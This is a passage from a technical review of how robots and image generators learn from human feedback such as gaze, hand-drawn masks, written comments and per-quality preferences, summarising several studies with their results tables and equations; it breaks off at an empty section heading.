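The method only works when the penalty has a very small weight, and a weight ten times higher removes the gain. Attention-Align used a weight of 0.1. The two penalties have different scales, so their weights aren't directly comparable, but too strong a penalty may be part of the reason Attention-Align failed. The robot also had an easier task than the game-playing agents, since it started from a pretrained model and copied demonstrations instead of learning by trial and error.

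More than half of the gain on these six tasks, 7.7 of 14 points, did not require recording anyone's gaze. The 73.5% may also be slightly inflated because it is the best of three settings. On the other twelve tasks the gain was 8.8 points, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

### Marks on demonstrations

People without an eye tracker can mark the relevant objects by hand. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues had people stick small printed markers on these objects and name objects aloud while they steered a robot arm. Software turned the markers and words into boxes and blacked out everything outside the boxes in each training image. After the policy had learned from these images, a second network learned to extract the same information from unmasked images, so the trained robot needed neither markers nor words.

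Ten people taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine, for five minutes with markers and words and five minutes without. Adding the markers and words left time for about nine demonstrations instead of eleven. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on about seven minutes of each kind of demonstration. The robots succeeded in more than 77% of tests when trained with the markers and words, and in about 40% when trained without them.

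Explaining fewer demonstrations was thus a better use of the time than giving more of them. But the markers also gave the robot the objects' positions during training, information that a marked region alone doesn't provide. The tests covered only nine arrangements of the table, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

Dai and colleagues also tested a method in which people scribble on the relevant objects and the robot must find those objects again in every new image. The method succeeded in less than 15% of tests, even with an expert teacher. One suspected reason is that the detector lost objects while the robot was working, especially once the gripper touched them, which left the robot without the marks it needed as input.

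### Pointing while the robot works

That dependence is easiest to justify when the target is hard to describe. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), Zuo, Li and colleagues used a person's gaze to show a humanoid robot its target. The user wears eye-tracking glasses, looks at an object and says a keyword. SAM 3 turns the gaze point into a mask, and the system finds the matching object in the robot's own view. The robot receives its camera image with the object outlined, and a summary of the object's position and appearance goes directly to the part of the network that plans movements.

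Zuo and colleagues compared this with a robot that received only words, and with two methods, RoboGround and ControlVLA, that turn words into a mask. All four methods used the same pretrained model and demonstrations, and those that relied on words got the most specific description available. The table shows percentage success rates over 50 trials per task.

| Task | Words only | RoboGround | ControlVLA | Gaze |
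|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of several cups | 44 | 94 | 62 | 92 |
| Pick one of several pieces of bread | 18 | 32 | 32 | 96 |
| Pick a transparent bottle | 14 | 24 | 28 | 84 |
| Grasp a hammer by its handle | 24 | 26 | 28 | 62 |
| Mean of all 15 tasks | 23.2 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 83.5 |

RoboGround did as well as gaze on cups, which differ in colour and pattern, but succeeded a third as often on bread. A mark is most useful when there are several similar objects or when the target is one part of an object.

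ControlVLA also feeds its masks into the network differently, so the 42-point lead over it doesn't measure the value of pointing alone. The way a mask is fed in has a large effect. When the robot had to put bread in a bowl, it succeeded in 17 of 60 trials without gaze, 34 with only the outline, 40 with only the direct signal and 55 with both.

A cleaner comparison found a much smaller difference. In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same model for simulated kitchens. One received a full description of the task. The other received only "Pick the object and place it", with the target highlighted in green and the destination in blue. Over 800 episodes, the version with highlights succeeded 31% of the time and the version with the description 27%, a difference that could be due to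 chance. With three extra objects near the target, the figures were 20% and 11%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator supplied perfect highlights at every step, so marks from people would probably help less.

Pointing also lets the user change the target midway, though the robot often fails to follow the change. After such a change, Zuo and colleagues' robot succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 and 4 for the two methods that turn words into masks. They also report that the system can lose the target when something blocks the view or the user's head moves quickly. Gaze can also be misleading, because people look at things they don't want.

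### Marking what is wrong with a picture

For image generators, people usually mark faults. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, used such regions to keep training from changing the rest of the picture. Their method rewards a better image but subtracts a penalty for differences outside the faulty region:

$$r(\hat{I}) - \beta \left\lVert (1 - M) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I}) \right\rVert$$

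Here *Î*₀ is the original model's image, *Î* is the new model's image from the same prompt and starting noise, *r* is the reward, *M* is 1 on the faulty region, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model trained on people's marks predicts the location of visual flaws such as distorted fingers, so nobody has to mark each training image.

On 100 prompts, raters found that training with the penalty reduced such flaws in 56% of images and made them worse in 7%. Without the penalty, the same reward reduced them in 54% and made them worse in 23%. Using the region therefore helped mainly by keeping flaws from getting worse. Xing and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model that makes many such errors, so newer generators may benefit less.

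Marking regions can also make written criticism more useful. For *EditRefiner* (2026), Xu, Duan and colleagues had annotators draw boxes around about 60,000 visual flaws and 80,000 failures to follow instructions in edited pictures. Each box has a written explanation, which ChatGPT-5 drafted and three people checked. A system trained on these data finds faults and has an image editor repair them. With one editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, written diagnoses alone raised the average quality score by 2%, while the full system with masks raised it by 9%. The full system also repeats its repairs, and its gain after one round was only 4%, so part of its advantage comes from repetition. The system's own judge produced these scores, but the full system also did better on three outside benchmarks.

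*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, finer-grained feedback on generated images can produce a worse model than simple judgements.

### What a region cannot express

A marked region shows where something is, but not which of its properties matters. In one of Dai and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot had to open a drawer if a bulb was lit and move a sliding door if it wasn't. Marking the bulb drew the robot's attention to it, but the robot had to learn from the demonstrations that the correct action depended on whether the bulb was lit. A box can also contain a spurious cue. In another task, the bowl that the robot had to pull always held a toy eggplant during training, so any box around the bowl included the eggplant.

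Marked regions need an additional convention to show the order of actions. In Staley and colleagues' kitchens, a green highlight means "take this" and a blue one means "put it there" only because the robot was trained with those colours. For longer movements, *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) describes a program that draws a line through the planned positions in order and adds an arrowhead to show the direction, which makes the marking closer to a diagram than to a segmentation mask.

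Degree and manner are harder to show with a marked region. If the gripper stops short of a cup, marking the cup doesn't show the robot how far to move. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), the useful part of a person's correction seemed to be how large the robot's error was and when it happened. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the example of a person asking the robot to close its gripper slowly so that a baseball doesn't slip. The person would mark the same ball whether the gripper should close quickly or slowly.

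A person also can't outline something that isn't in the image. If the apple is in a cupboard, the owner can mark the cupboard door, but the robot then has to interpret the mark as referring to something behind the door. Xing and colleagues face the same limit when a generator leaves out an object the user asked for, because the fault has no clear location. Style and overall appeal have no location either. For these qualities, Xing and colleagues suggest marking the whole image, which removes the penalty and reduces their method to ordinary training on a score.

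## Learning from sentences

A sentence can express manner, order and things outside the image, which are hard to convey with a mask. But a sentence needs more interpretation before an agent can learn from it than a yes, which is easy to turn into a number, or a mask, which is already an image.

An agent can learn from a sentence in three main ways. The policy can receive the sentence as an extra input, a program can turn it into rewards, or the sentence can name the quality that a person is judging, such as speed or cleanliness.

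### Comments as an input to the policy

The templated sentences in *Good Time to Ask* answered a robot's questions, while *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) used comments on an agent's actions. The agent moves through a grid of rooms, doors and coloured objects, sees part of the grid as an image, and follows instructions such as "pick up the blue key".

The agent learns by imitating recorded episodes. A planner produced the recordings, but in about two thirds of them a program replaced some of the planner's actions with random ones, which the planner then had to correct. An agent that copies these recordings also copies the mistakes, so a program adds comments that help tell the mistakes from the correct actions. When an action completes part of the task or involves the wrong object, the comment gives a judgement and an explanation. In the tests with mazes and obstacles, the program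 comments on actions that can't work, such as walking into a closed door.

Sentence-BERT, a language model that stays unchanged during training, converts each comment into a list of numbers. The policy receives this list along with the instruction, the images and the earlier actions, and predicts the next action. Some versions also predict the next comment, which should help them learn the consequences of their actions.

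To compare these comments fairly with numerical feedback, McCallum and colleagues used the same rules to produce graded rewards that arrive as often as the comments. For example, the agent receives 0.5 for completing one of two subtasks and loses 0.01 for an action that can't work. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training signal | New colour-shape pairs | New colours | New locations | Longer instructions | Larger mazes | More obstacles | All |
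|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, good recordings only | 16.9 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 70.3 | 82.2 | 33.1 |
| None, mixed recordings | 15.1 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 44.4 | 75.1 | 83.1 | 39.1 |
| Graded rewards | 69.6 | 68.0 | 19.7 | 69.8 | 80.6 | 87.3 | 65.8 |
| Graded rewards, with prediction | 69.4 | 68.8 | 21.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Comments | 68.0 | 66.5 | 13.8 | 59.1 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 62.8 |
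| Comments, with prediction | 69.7 | 69.1 | 14.6 | 66.1 | 79.2 | 85.9 | 64.1 |
| Both | 70.3 | 66.6 | 17.7 | 67.3 | 78.0 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Both, with prediction | 71.7 | 68.6 | 20.3 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 81.6 | 65.0 |

Comments and graded rewards did about equally well, and combining them barely raised success. Both signals helped most with new colours and new combinations of colour and shape, where success more than quadrupled. In the mazes, agents already did well without feedback.

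The near-tie between numbers and comments makes sense because the same events triggered both. The comments also contained explanations, but an agent that already had the instruction and the image probably learned little from them. If the two work equally well, the person can give whichever is easier, and McCallum and colleagues expect comments to be harder to give in many settings.

In a preliminary test, they also tried a single reward at the end of each episode. The success rate was 13.7%, compared with 12.7% with no feedback and 69.5% with graded rewards. This is only weak evidence against yes-or-no feedback in general, because every recorded episode ended in success, so the answer was always yes and carried no information. The graded rewards take only a few values, so a thumbs up or down at the right moments might have worked nearly as well.

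The benefit of combining comments with rewards was clearer when the training data were worse. The next table shows the success rates (%) for picking up objects and putting them next to others, without the prediction task.

| Training signal | All recordings | Flawed recordings only | A quarter of the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Graded rewards | 69.6 | 62.3 | 53.6 |
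| Comments | 68.0 | 61.2 | 50.7 |
| Both | 70.3 | 65.6 | 53.4 |

Without the good recordings, the agent with both signals lost 4.7 points, while the agents with one signal lost about seven. With a quarter of the data, the agent that learned from comments succeeded three times as often as plain imitation did with all of it.

McCallum and colleagues also tested how much the trained agent depends on the comments by withholding them and replacing them with random English sentences at random moments. In another test, the agent sometimes repeated its previous action instead of taking the one it had chosen, as might happen with faulty hardware. The table shows the share of its normal performance that the agent kept in each test.

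| Disturbance | Comments, with prediction | Comments and rewards, with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | 75% | 78% |
| Random sentences | Performance collapsed | 70–80% |
| No comments | Performance collapsed | 70–80% |

Neither the rewards nor the prediction task alone prevented the collapse. Perhaps the agent needed the rewards to track its progress and the prediction task to make up for the missing comment. A simpler remedy might be to leave out some comments during training, which helped the robot in *Good Time to Ask* cope with an absent teacher.

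### Turning praise and advice into rewards

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and influential method for turning comments into rewards. In the paper's game, a learner steers a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who can see what each shape is worth, then types any comment they like.

A sentiment program scores how positive the message is. The learner also has to work out which shapes the message is about, and this depends on the kind of message:

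| Message | Shapes it refers to |
|---|---|
| "Good job" | Those the robot has just collected |
| "Top left would have been better" | Those in the top-left corner |
| "Pink circles are good" | Pink circles |

The method then assumes that the sentiment score ζ reflects the average value of these shapes:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

Here *f* lists the share of each kind of shape and *w* lists the unknown values. Suppose the robot has collected two pink circles and a yellow triangle, and the message "Good job" scores +17. The learner spreads the credit over everything the robot collected. With the study's settings, the estimated value of a pink circle rises from 0 to about 19.7 and that of a yellow triangle to about 9.8, even if the triangle was a mistake. If the message were "Pink circles are good" with the same score, the credit would go only to pink circles, whose estimated value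 would rise to about 16.7.

Among 104 pairs of human teachers and learners, 63% of episodes contained praise or criticism, 34% descriptions and 6% suggestions of what the learner should have done. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved to praise as the learner improved. A system that accepts only praise would therefore miss the most specific advice early on, when the learner needs it most.

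Sumers and colleagues then had 148 people teach three artificial learners. The plain version of the method reached 34.7% of the highest possible score, and a neural network trained on the human games reached 35.0%. The third learner, which added two assumptions to the plain version, reached 42.8%. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and lowered the value of anything the teacher didn't mention. Human learners reached 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score.

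The extra assumptions suit a game with nine kinds of shape but would be risky in a kitchen, where an owner who mentions only the apple may still care about the glass beside it. The method also relied on hand-written lists of words for each colour, shape and corner, which would be hard to extend to everything in a home.

### "Farther from the stove"

Many comments ask for a change without saying how large it should be. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, developed a way to learn rewards from these. They first trained two networks on pairs of robot movements, each with a sentence describing the difference. One network converts a movement into a list of numbers φ, and the other converts a sentence into a list ψ of the same length. For movements A and B and a sentence describing the change from A to B, the loss is

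$$L_{\text{align}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This loss is small when ψ points in the direction of the change. Adding the numbers for "farther from the stove" to those for a movement then gives the numbers for a movement that stays farther away, without the robot having to carry it out.

The reward model learns two things from each sentence. The person prefers the imagined movement τ̂ to the original τ, and probably also to the movements τ̃ that other sentences would have produced, since they chose this sentence over the others. Using the Bradley-Terry model for both gives the loss for one sentence:

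$$L = -\ln P(\hat\tau \succ \tau) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P(\hat\tau \succ \tilde\tau_j)$$

where *k* is the number of other sentences that the program samples.

Suppose the reward is 0.5 times the distance from the stove plus 0.5 times the speed, and each sentence raises one of these by 1. The first probability is then σ(0.5) = 0.62. If "move faster" is the only other sentence, the second is σ(0) = 0.5. Training raises the weight on distance, which increases both probabilities, and lowers the weight on speed, which increases the second. A choice between two clips would be more ambiguous than a sentence if the clip with more distance were also the faster one.

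Ten people gave feedback to a robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and made 20 comparisons between two clips. In a survey, they rated comments 23.9% higher on average than comparisons. Comments also took 11.3% less time per request, including typing. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. However, eight people found comparisons convenient and six found comments convenient.

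The time saving is plausible because commenting requires watching only one clip. The saving should grow with longer clips and could disappear with very short ones. Typing still took effort, which may be why some people found choosing between clips more convenient.

The study favoured comments by directing participants to the same three things the training sentences covered: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. People at home would probably mention other things. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't handle comments about objects missing from its training data.

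Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* by choosing which clip to show next. Their program picks a clip for which it can't predict the person's comment but estimates that the person will be sure what to say. In a further study with ten people, this raised ratings by 8.31% compared with choosing clips at random.

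In simulation, comments also worked better than comparisons, but the simulated person was close to ideal for the method. It tended to mention the quality where improvement would add the most value, an assumption built into the second part of the loss. Real people may mention whatever is easiest to notice. Hirota and colleagues also note that the same ten people took part in both the study of comments against comparisons and an earlier one on correcting a single movement, and that this overlap may have influenced their answers.

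### A language model as interpreter

A large language model can replace both the word lists and the special training on pairs of movements. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, tested this with 26 people and an agent that had to follow a hidden path across a grid. The people could see the path. Pictures of objects such as a clock or a couch served as landmarks. Each round went as follows:

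1. The agent followed the ten-step path it currently considered best.
2. The person typed a comment, such as "Go above the clock".
3. GPT-4o received the comment, the agent's path and the positions of the landmarks, and labelled individual squares as good or bad.
4. The agent updated its estimates for those squares and planned a new path.

An unlabelled square starts with an estimated 50% chance of being on the path. One good label raises this to 75% and one bad label lowers it to 25%. A comment can refer to squares the agent has never visited, which a judgement of its path can't do. After one comment, the agent's error fell by 42%, more than it did with correct labels for every square the agent had visited.

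The table shows how often the agent had learned the exact path after four rounds.

| Feedback | Exact path learned (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct total score for the path | 0 |
| Correct label for every visited square | 25.0 |
| Written verdict on the whole path | 0 |
| Choice between two paths | 0 |
| Comments, without writing instructions | 0 |
| Comments, with writing instructions | 25.5 |

The agent's remaining error was significantly lower when it learned from sentences than from comparisons, but only if people had received writing instructions. Without the instructions, the two errors were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.55). The instructions asked people to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts, directions such as "turn right", and references to the hidden path or its end, because the system could not use them. They recommended judging particular steps or places near the landmarks.

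Comments averaged about 17 words in both groups, so better writing didn't mean longer comments. But typing 17 words takes about 26 seconds at 40 words per minute, and someone could probably choose between several pairs of drawn paths in that time. The experiment matched the number of rounds rather than the time people spent, so the advantage per minute is less certain than it appears from the table.

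The zero for written verdicts also calls for cautious interpretation, because Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested a much simpler version of the method they attribute to Sumers and colleagues. They asked people only how good the path was and applied the score to every square, while the original method also identifies what a comment refers to.

Even with instructions, only about 71% of the labels were correct, compared with 64% for the labels that the program derived from comparisons. Checking several language models against each other could help. In one test with five models, 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, but only 43% of the labels that a single model produced were.

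Other models received the same comments. With writing instructions, success ranged from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 to 31.4% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning. Without them, no model exceeded 8.8%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably make better guesses. But no model can locate the path in "follow the gray path" if its input doesn't include that path.

Two further tests, with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, are weaker evidence because one of the researchers wrote the comments. In the cube test, the agent had to form an orange X on the front face. It succeeded with ten comments but made almost no progress with ten comparisons between videos. However, the first comment stated that the goal was an orange X, which a single choice between two videos cannot convey. The result shows the value of stating the goal, which is different from judging an attempt.

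### Naming the quality being judged

A person can also use words to say what a yes-or-no judgement is about. In one recording, a robot might move toast with a spatula and drop it, while in another it uses its gripper and puts the toast neatly on the plate. Someone choosing the better recording must weigh hygiene against neatness, and the robot can't tell which one determined the choice.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people make a separate choice for each quality. The reward model receives the name of the quality together with the recording, and gives a score for that quality alone. For a pair of recordings with *K* judgements, the loss adds up the usual Bradley-Terry terms:

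$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \sigma\left(r(\text{chosen}_k \mid l_k) - r(\text{rejected}_k \mid l_k)\right)$$

Here *lₖ* is the name of the *k*-th quality and *r* is the score. Suppose the model scores the spatula recording one point higher for speed, and both recordings equally for hygiene. If the person picks the spatula recording for both qualities, the losses are 0.31 for speed and 0.69 for hygiene. The hygiene loss is larger because the model does not yet score the spatula recording higher for that quality.

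Because the names are ordinary words, a pretrained model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. For the toast task, people used 41 different names, which Torne and colleagues grouped into six topics.

The policy then learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, with their scores for each quality included in its text input. During deployment, the user asks for high scores on the qualities that matter. The user can also change priorities without retraining the policy, though someone has to choose sensible target scores.

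Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real robot arm, running each method 20 times per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | Set the table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube into the requested bowl | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitation with added successes | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| One overall choice, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
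| One overall choice, more pairs to match the labels | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Separate choice for each quality | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The method outperforms the next-best one, imitation with added successes, by an average of 38 percentage points, and a single overall choice with roughly as many labels by 41 points.

The cube task favours the new method because the robot has to put the cube in whichever bowl the user requests, and an overall preference cannot include that request. Without this task, the new method still leads imitation with added successes by about 33 points.

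According to the paper's appendix, people named the qualities themselves only in the toast task, while the researchers fixed the names in advance for the other three. The toast task, where the lead was 40 points, is therefore the best test of free wording. Most of the evidence supports asking about several qualities separately, whether or not the person picks the words.

### Five answers for one viewing

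Torne and colleagues report that separate choices are about 50% faster per label than overall choices. Their appendix gives the speed-up as about 1.85 times, so each separate choice takes roughly 54% as long as an overall choice. In the toast task, people gave 1,477 labels on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. If the speed-up applies there, judging a pair with separate choices takes about 2.7 times as long (5 × 0.54) as making one overall choice.

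The next table estimates the total time for the toast task, using the time for one overall choice as the unit.

| Method | Pairs watched | Labels | Estimated time | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall choice, same pairs | 295 | 295 | 295 | 0 |
| One overall choice, about as many labels | 1,492 | 1,492 | 1,492 | 10 |
| Separate choices | 295 | 1,477 | about 800 | 70 |

Separate choices therefore take more time per pair but less time for the same number of labels. In the second row, people making overall choices spent nearly twice as long as those making separate choices, and the robot still did far worse with their feedback, so time alone can't explain the gain from separate choices.

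The match was less exact for folding shorts. Collecting as many overall choices as there were separate labels would have taken too long, so Torne and colleagues stopped at 1,336. They still gave more time to these choices than to the separate labels.

People save time because they watch the recordings only once. If the 1.85 figure holds for pairs with five labels, watching takes about 58% of the time for an overall choice and deciding takes the other 42%. Asking about ten qualities would then make each label 2.1 times as fast, and the limit for any number of qualities would be about 2.4 times. Adding more questions therefore soon stops being worthwhile, especially if people get tired of answering.

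### When the extra information matters

Two simulated tasks help explain why separate judgements sometimes help a lot and sometimes very little. Both replaced words with fixed qualities and a separate output for each quality, so they test the effect of the added information without the language.

In one task, the robot had to put bread and a can into the correct boxes, in order and without dropping them. Separate judgements led to a success rate of 0.84 ± 0.09, compared with 0.79 ± 0.06 for the same number of overall choices. With only three training runs per method, that gap is well within the error. Imitation with added successes reached 0.09, so nearly all of the improvement came from using preferences of either kind. The separate qualities mostly agree in this task, since a run with everything in place and nothing dropped is better on every count. An overall choice probably loses little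 information in such cases.

The other task was to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included fast runs to the left peg but only slow runs to the right one, so an overall choice could leave it unclear whether the correct peg or the higher speed was being rewarded. With separate judgements, the robot combined the correct peg with the higher speed and took 253 steps, compared with 392 with the same number of overall choices. The success rates were 100% and 95%.

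The same reasoning explains the difference between *FOSSIL* and the experiments with real people. McCallum and colleagues gave the rival signal nearly everything that the comments contained, so language could add little. A sentence can add more when the alternative is a simple choice, because it can give the reason for preferring one of two clips or identify a better square that neither of two paths crosses.

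The learner must also be able to use what the sentence adds. When McCallum and colleagues tested locations that had never been targets in training, comments raised success from 2.8% to only 13.8%, while graded rewards raised it to 19.7%. They suspect that the agent couldn't connect words such as "left" to positions in the image, which graded rewards didn't require.

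## Wrong, misleading and missing feedback

Most of the agents described so far learned from feedback that was correct and always arrived. But people give answers that fit more than one explanation, press the wrong button, draw sloppy outlines, use words the agent doesn't know, and stop giving feedback when they leave the room. The damage from such feedback often doesn't show up in an ordinary test, because the test resembles the training.

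### Correct answers that teach the wrong thing

Suppose an owner always prefers the clip in which the robot picks up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is always red. Every answer is correct but also fits a preference for red. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built this situation in a simulator. Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason such as "the cube is larger" to each choice between two clips.

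The larger cube was red when the robot had to pick up or pull it, and blue when it had to place or push it. For each task, a program made 1,000 comparisons between a clip with the larger cube and a clip with the smaller one. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still gave the right clip the higher score, with 0.5 being the result expected from guessing.

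A trainable network converts a clip into a list of numbers φ. A fixed language model converts the task description into a list θ and the reason into a list ψ. The clip's score is φ · θ, the sum of the products of matching numbers. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\text{reason}} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\psi \cdot \psi}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\text{rest}} = \phi - \phi_{\text{reason}}$$

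Multiplying each part by θ gives its contribution to the score. In the stricter version of ReCouPLe, the reason part alone has to explain the person's choice through the Bradley-Terry model. A penalty grows with the squared difference between the two clips' remainders, and another term keeps the reason part from making up the whole score.

Here is an example with two numbers per list, where ψ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0):

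| Clip | φ | Reason part | Remainder | Score from reason | Score from remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red cube | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Small blue cube | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The totals differ by 2, so an ordinary reward model gives the correct clip a probability of 0.88, and further training on this pair would change the model little. But half of that difference comes from the remainder, which in this example reflects colour. After the swap, the large blue cube scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the small red one 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5.

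ReCouPLe calculates the probability from the reason part alone, where the difference is 1. The probability is therefore 0.73, which leaves room for further learning. ReCouPLe also adds a penalty of (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1, before weighting, for the difference in the remainders. Once training has removed that difference, the large cube scores higher whatever its colour.

The table shows accuracy after the swap. Except in the first row, the model trained on both tasks together.

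| Training | Pick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only, one task at a time | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Comparisons only | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Reasons, simple use | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Stricter version, reasons on a quarter of the pairs | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Stricter version, 16 paraphrases of the reason | 0.87 | 0.97 |

With the original colours, the methods in the first five rows all scored at least 0.94, so a test on familiar scenes would not have revealed the problem.

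The simple way to use reasons is to train a second score, φ · ψ, to be higher for the preferred clip. In the example above, that score is already 3 for the preferred clip and 1 for the other, so training has almost nothing to correct and colour still affects the main score. The looser version of ReCouPLe allows the remainders to differ as long as the reason part differs more, which was apparently too lenient here.

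Collecting more comparisons helped less than adding reasons. On the picking task, accuracy was 0.73 with 200 comparisons that included reasons and 0.69 with 2,000 that did not, probably because in each task every additional comparison contained the same coincidence.

The jump from 0.54 to 0.82 is a favourable case, though, and part of it comes from training on two tasks, as the second row shows. With four tasks, mean accuracy after the swap was almost the same for plain comparisons (0.86) and the stricter version (0.88). Reasons mattered more when the model was given camera images instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions. With images, a model trained on picking alone scored 0.17 after the swap, so it was relying mostly on colour. With images and four tasks, accuracy on picking was 0.53 for plain comparisons, 0.81 for the simple use of reasons and 0.96 for ReCouPLe, so the simple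 method does help in some settings.

All the choices and reasons were synthetic, and the reasons were always right. A person who said "because it is red" would presumably push the model towards the cue it should ignore, but nobody has tested this. The paraphrases included "red cube is larger", which mentions the cue, and accuracy still rose.

A mask would not have helped here, since size and colour both lie inside the outline of the cube. A mask would probably have been enough in another of Hwang and colleagues' tests, where the background colour predicted the answer. After a swap, plain comparisons scored 0.23 and 0.11 on that test's two tasks, while the looser version of ReCouPLe, which did better here, scored 0.79 and 0.90. EXPAND directly targets this kind of cue by blurring everything outside the marked objects.

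If the designer suspects that the agent is using a misleading cue such as colour, the easiest fix is to include large cubes in both colours in the training scenes, which requires no new feedback. Reasons are more useful for cues that nobody anticipated.

### Flipped answers

A person who prefers A but presses B flips a label. The number of flipped labels matters less than it might seem, because some comparisons are much more important than others. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested RIME, a method that discards or reverses labels that are unlikely under its reward model. The table gives the average return of a simulated running robot, where higher is better.

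| Pairs with wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Similar clips the model is unsure about | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

At a 40% error rate, the robot still learned something when the errors were random, but nothing when they were on the pairs its reward model was unsure about, which are the pairs it most needs help with. For a simulated walker, however, errors on uncertain pairs did no more harm than random ones at rates up to 30%, and results varied a lot between the five runs.

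Errors can also be nearly harmless. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model acting as the teacher got 45.8% of the comparisons wrong, which is close to guessing. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the errors were random and equally frequent. Most of the model's mistakes were between almost identical images, where a wrong choice has little effect.

Filters like RIME work best against random errors. If the errors follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it, and correct labels then look surprising. In the running task, RIME came first in only 6% of cases when compared with three methods that have no filter.

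### Do some forms tolerate noise better?

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and descriptions, and added a comparable amount of noise to each. As the noise grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions.

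This supports natural language less than it seems to, because the "descriptions" were numbers, each giving the average reward for a cluster of similar situations. The noise added to them was also scaled to the rewards in the cluster, while the noise added to the ratings was scaled to the full ten-point range, so the amounts of noise may not have been equal. The study did not include masks.

The main evidence on misdrawn masks is still the 12.4-point loss in *Good Time to Ask*, where the robot had trained only on clean masks. Comparing that loss with the figures for flipped labels would require deciding how many wrong answers are as bad as a mask edge that is five pixels off. A sensible way to decide would be to have the same people give both forms of feedback and use their actual error rates, but no study here did this.

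### Sentences that vary too much

Language feedback can be wrong, or it can be right but still confuse the learner because similar events get very different descriptions. In *LAGEA*, Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this variation. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, commented on every attempt by a simulated robot arm. The system converted each comment into numbers and rewarded the arm for moving towards states that matched them, mostly around the decisive moments.

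In one version, the model wrote free text. In the other, it filled in a form with the outcome, an error code such as "failed grasp" or "bad approach direction", a one-sentence explanation, the decisive frames, a suggested fix and its confidence. The table shows success rates in per cent over three training runs. In the hidden-goal tasks, the arm did not receive the goal's position.

| Task | Free text | Form |
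|---|---|---|
| Press button, visible goal | 10 | 93 |
| Open drawer, visible goal | 97 | 100 |
| Open door, visible goal | 100 | 100 |
| Push, hidden goal | 67 | 100 |
| Open drawer, hidden goal | 100 | 100 |
| Open door, hidden goal | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 78.9 | 98.9 |

Two tasks account for nearly all of the 20-point gap. In the pushing task, the spread of the results implies that two free-text runs succeeded completely and one failed completely. In the button task, removing any one of four other parts of the system also cut the success rate to between 13% and 30%, so the task is fragile in general. The form may well help, but the average overstates the evidence for it.

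A language model wrote all the comments. People could fill in such a form too, and picking an error code would be quicker than typing, but some of their complaints would not be on the list. Having to pick the nearest code would then turn a clear comment into a wrong one.

### Comments from real users

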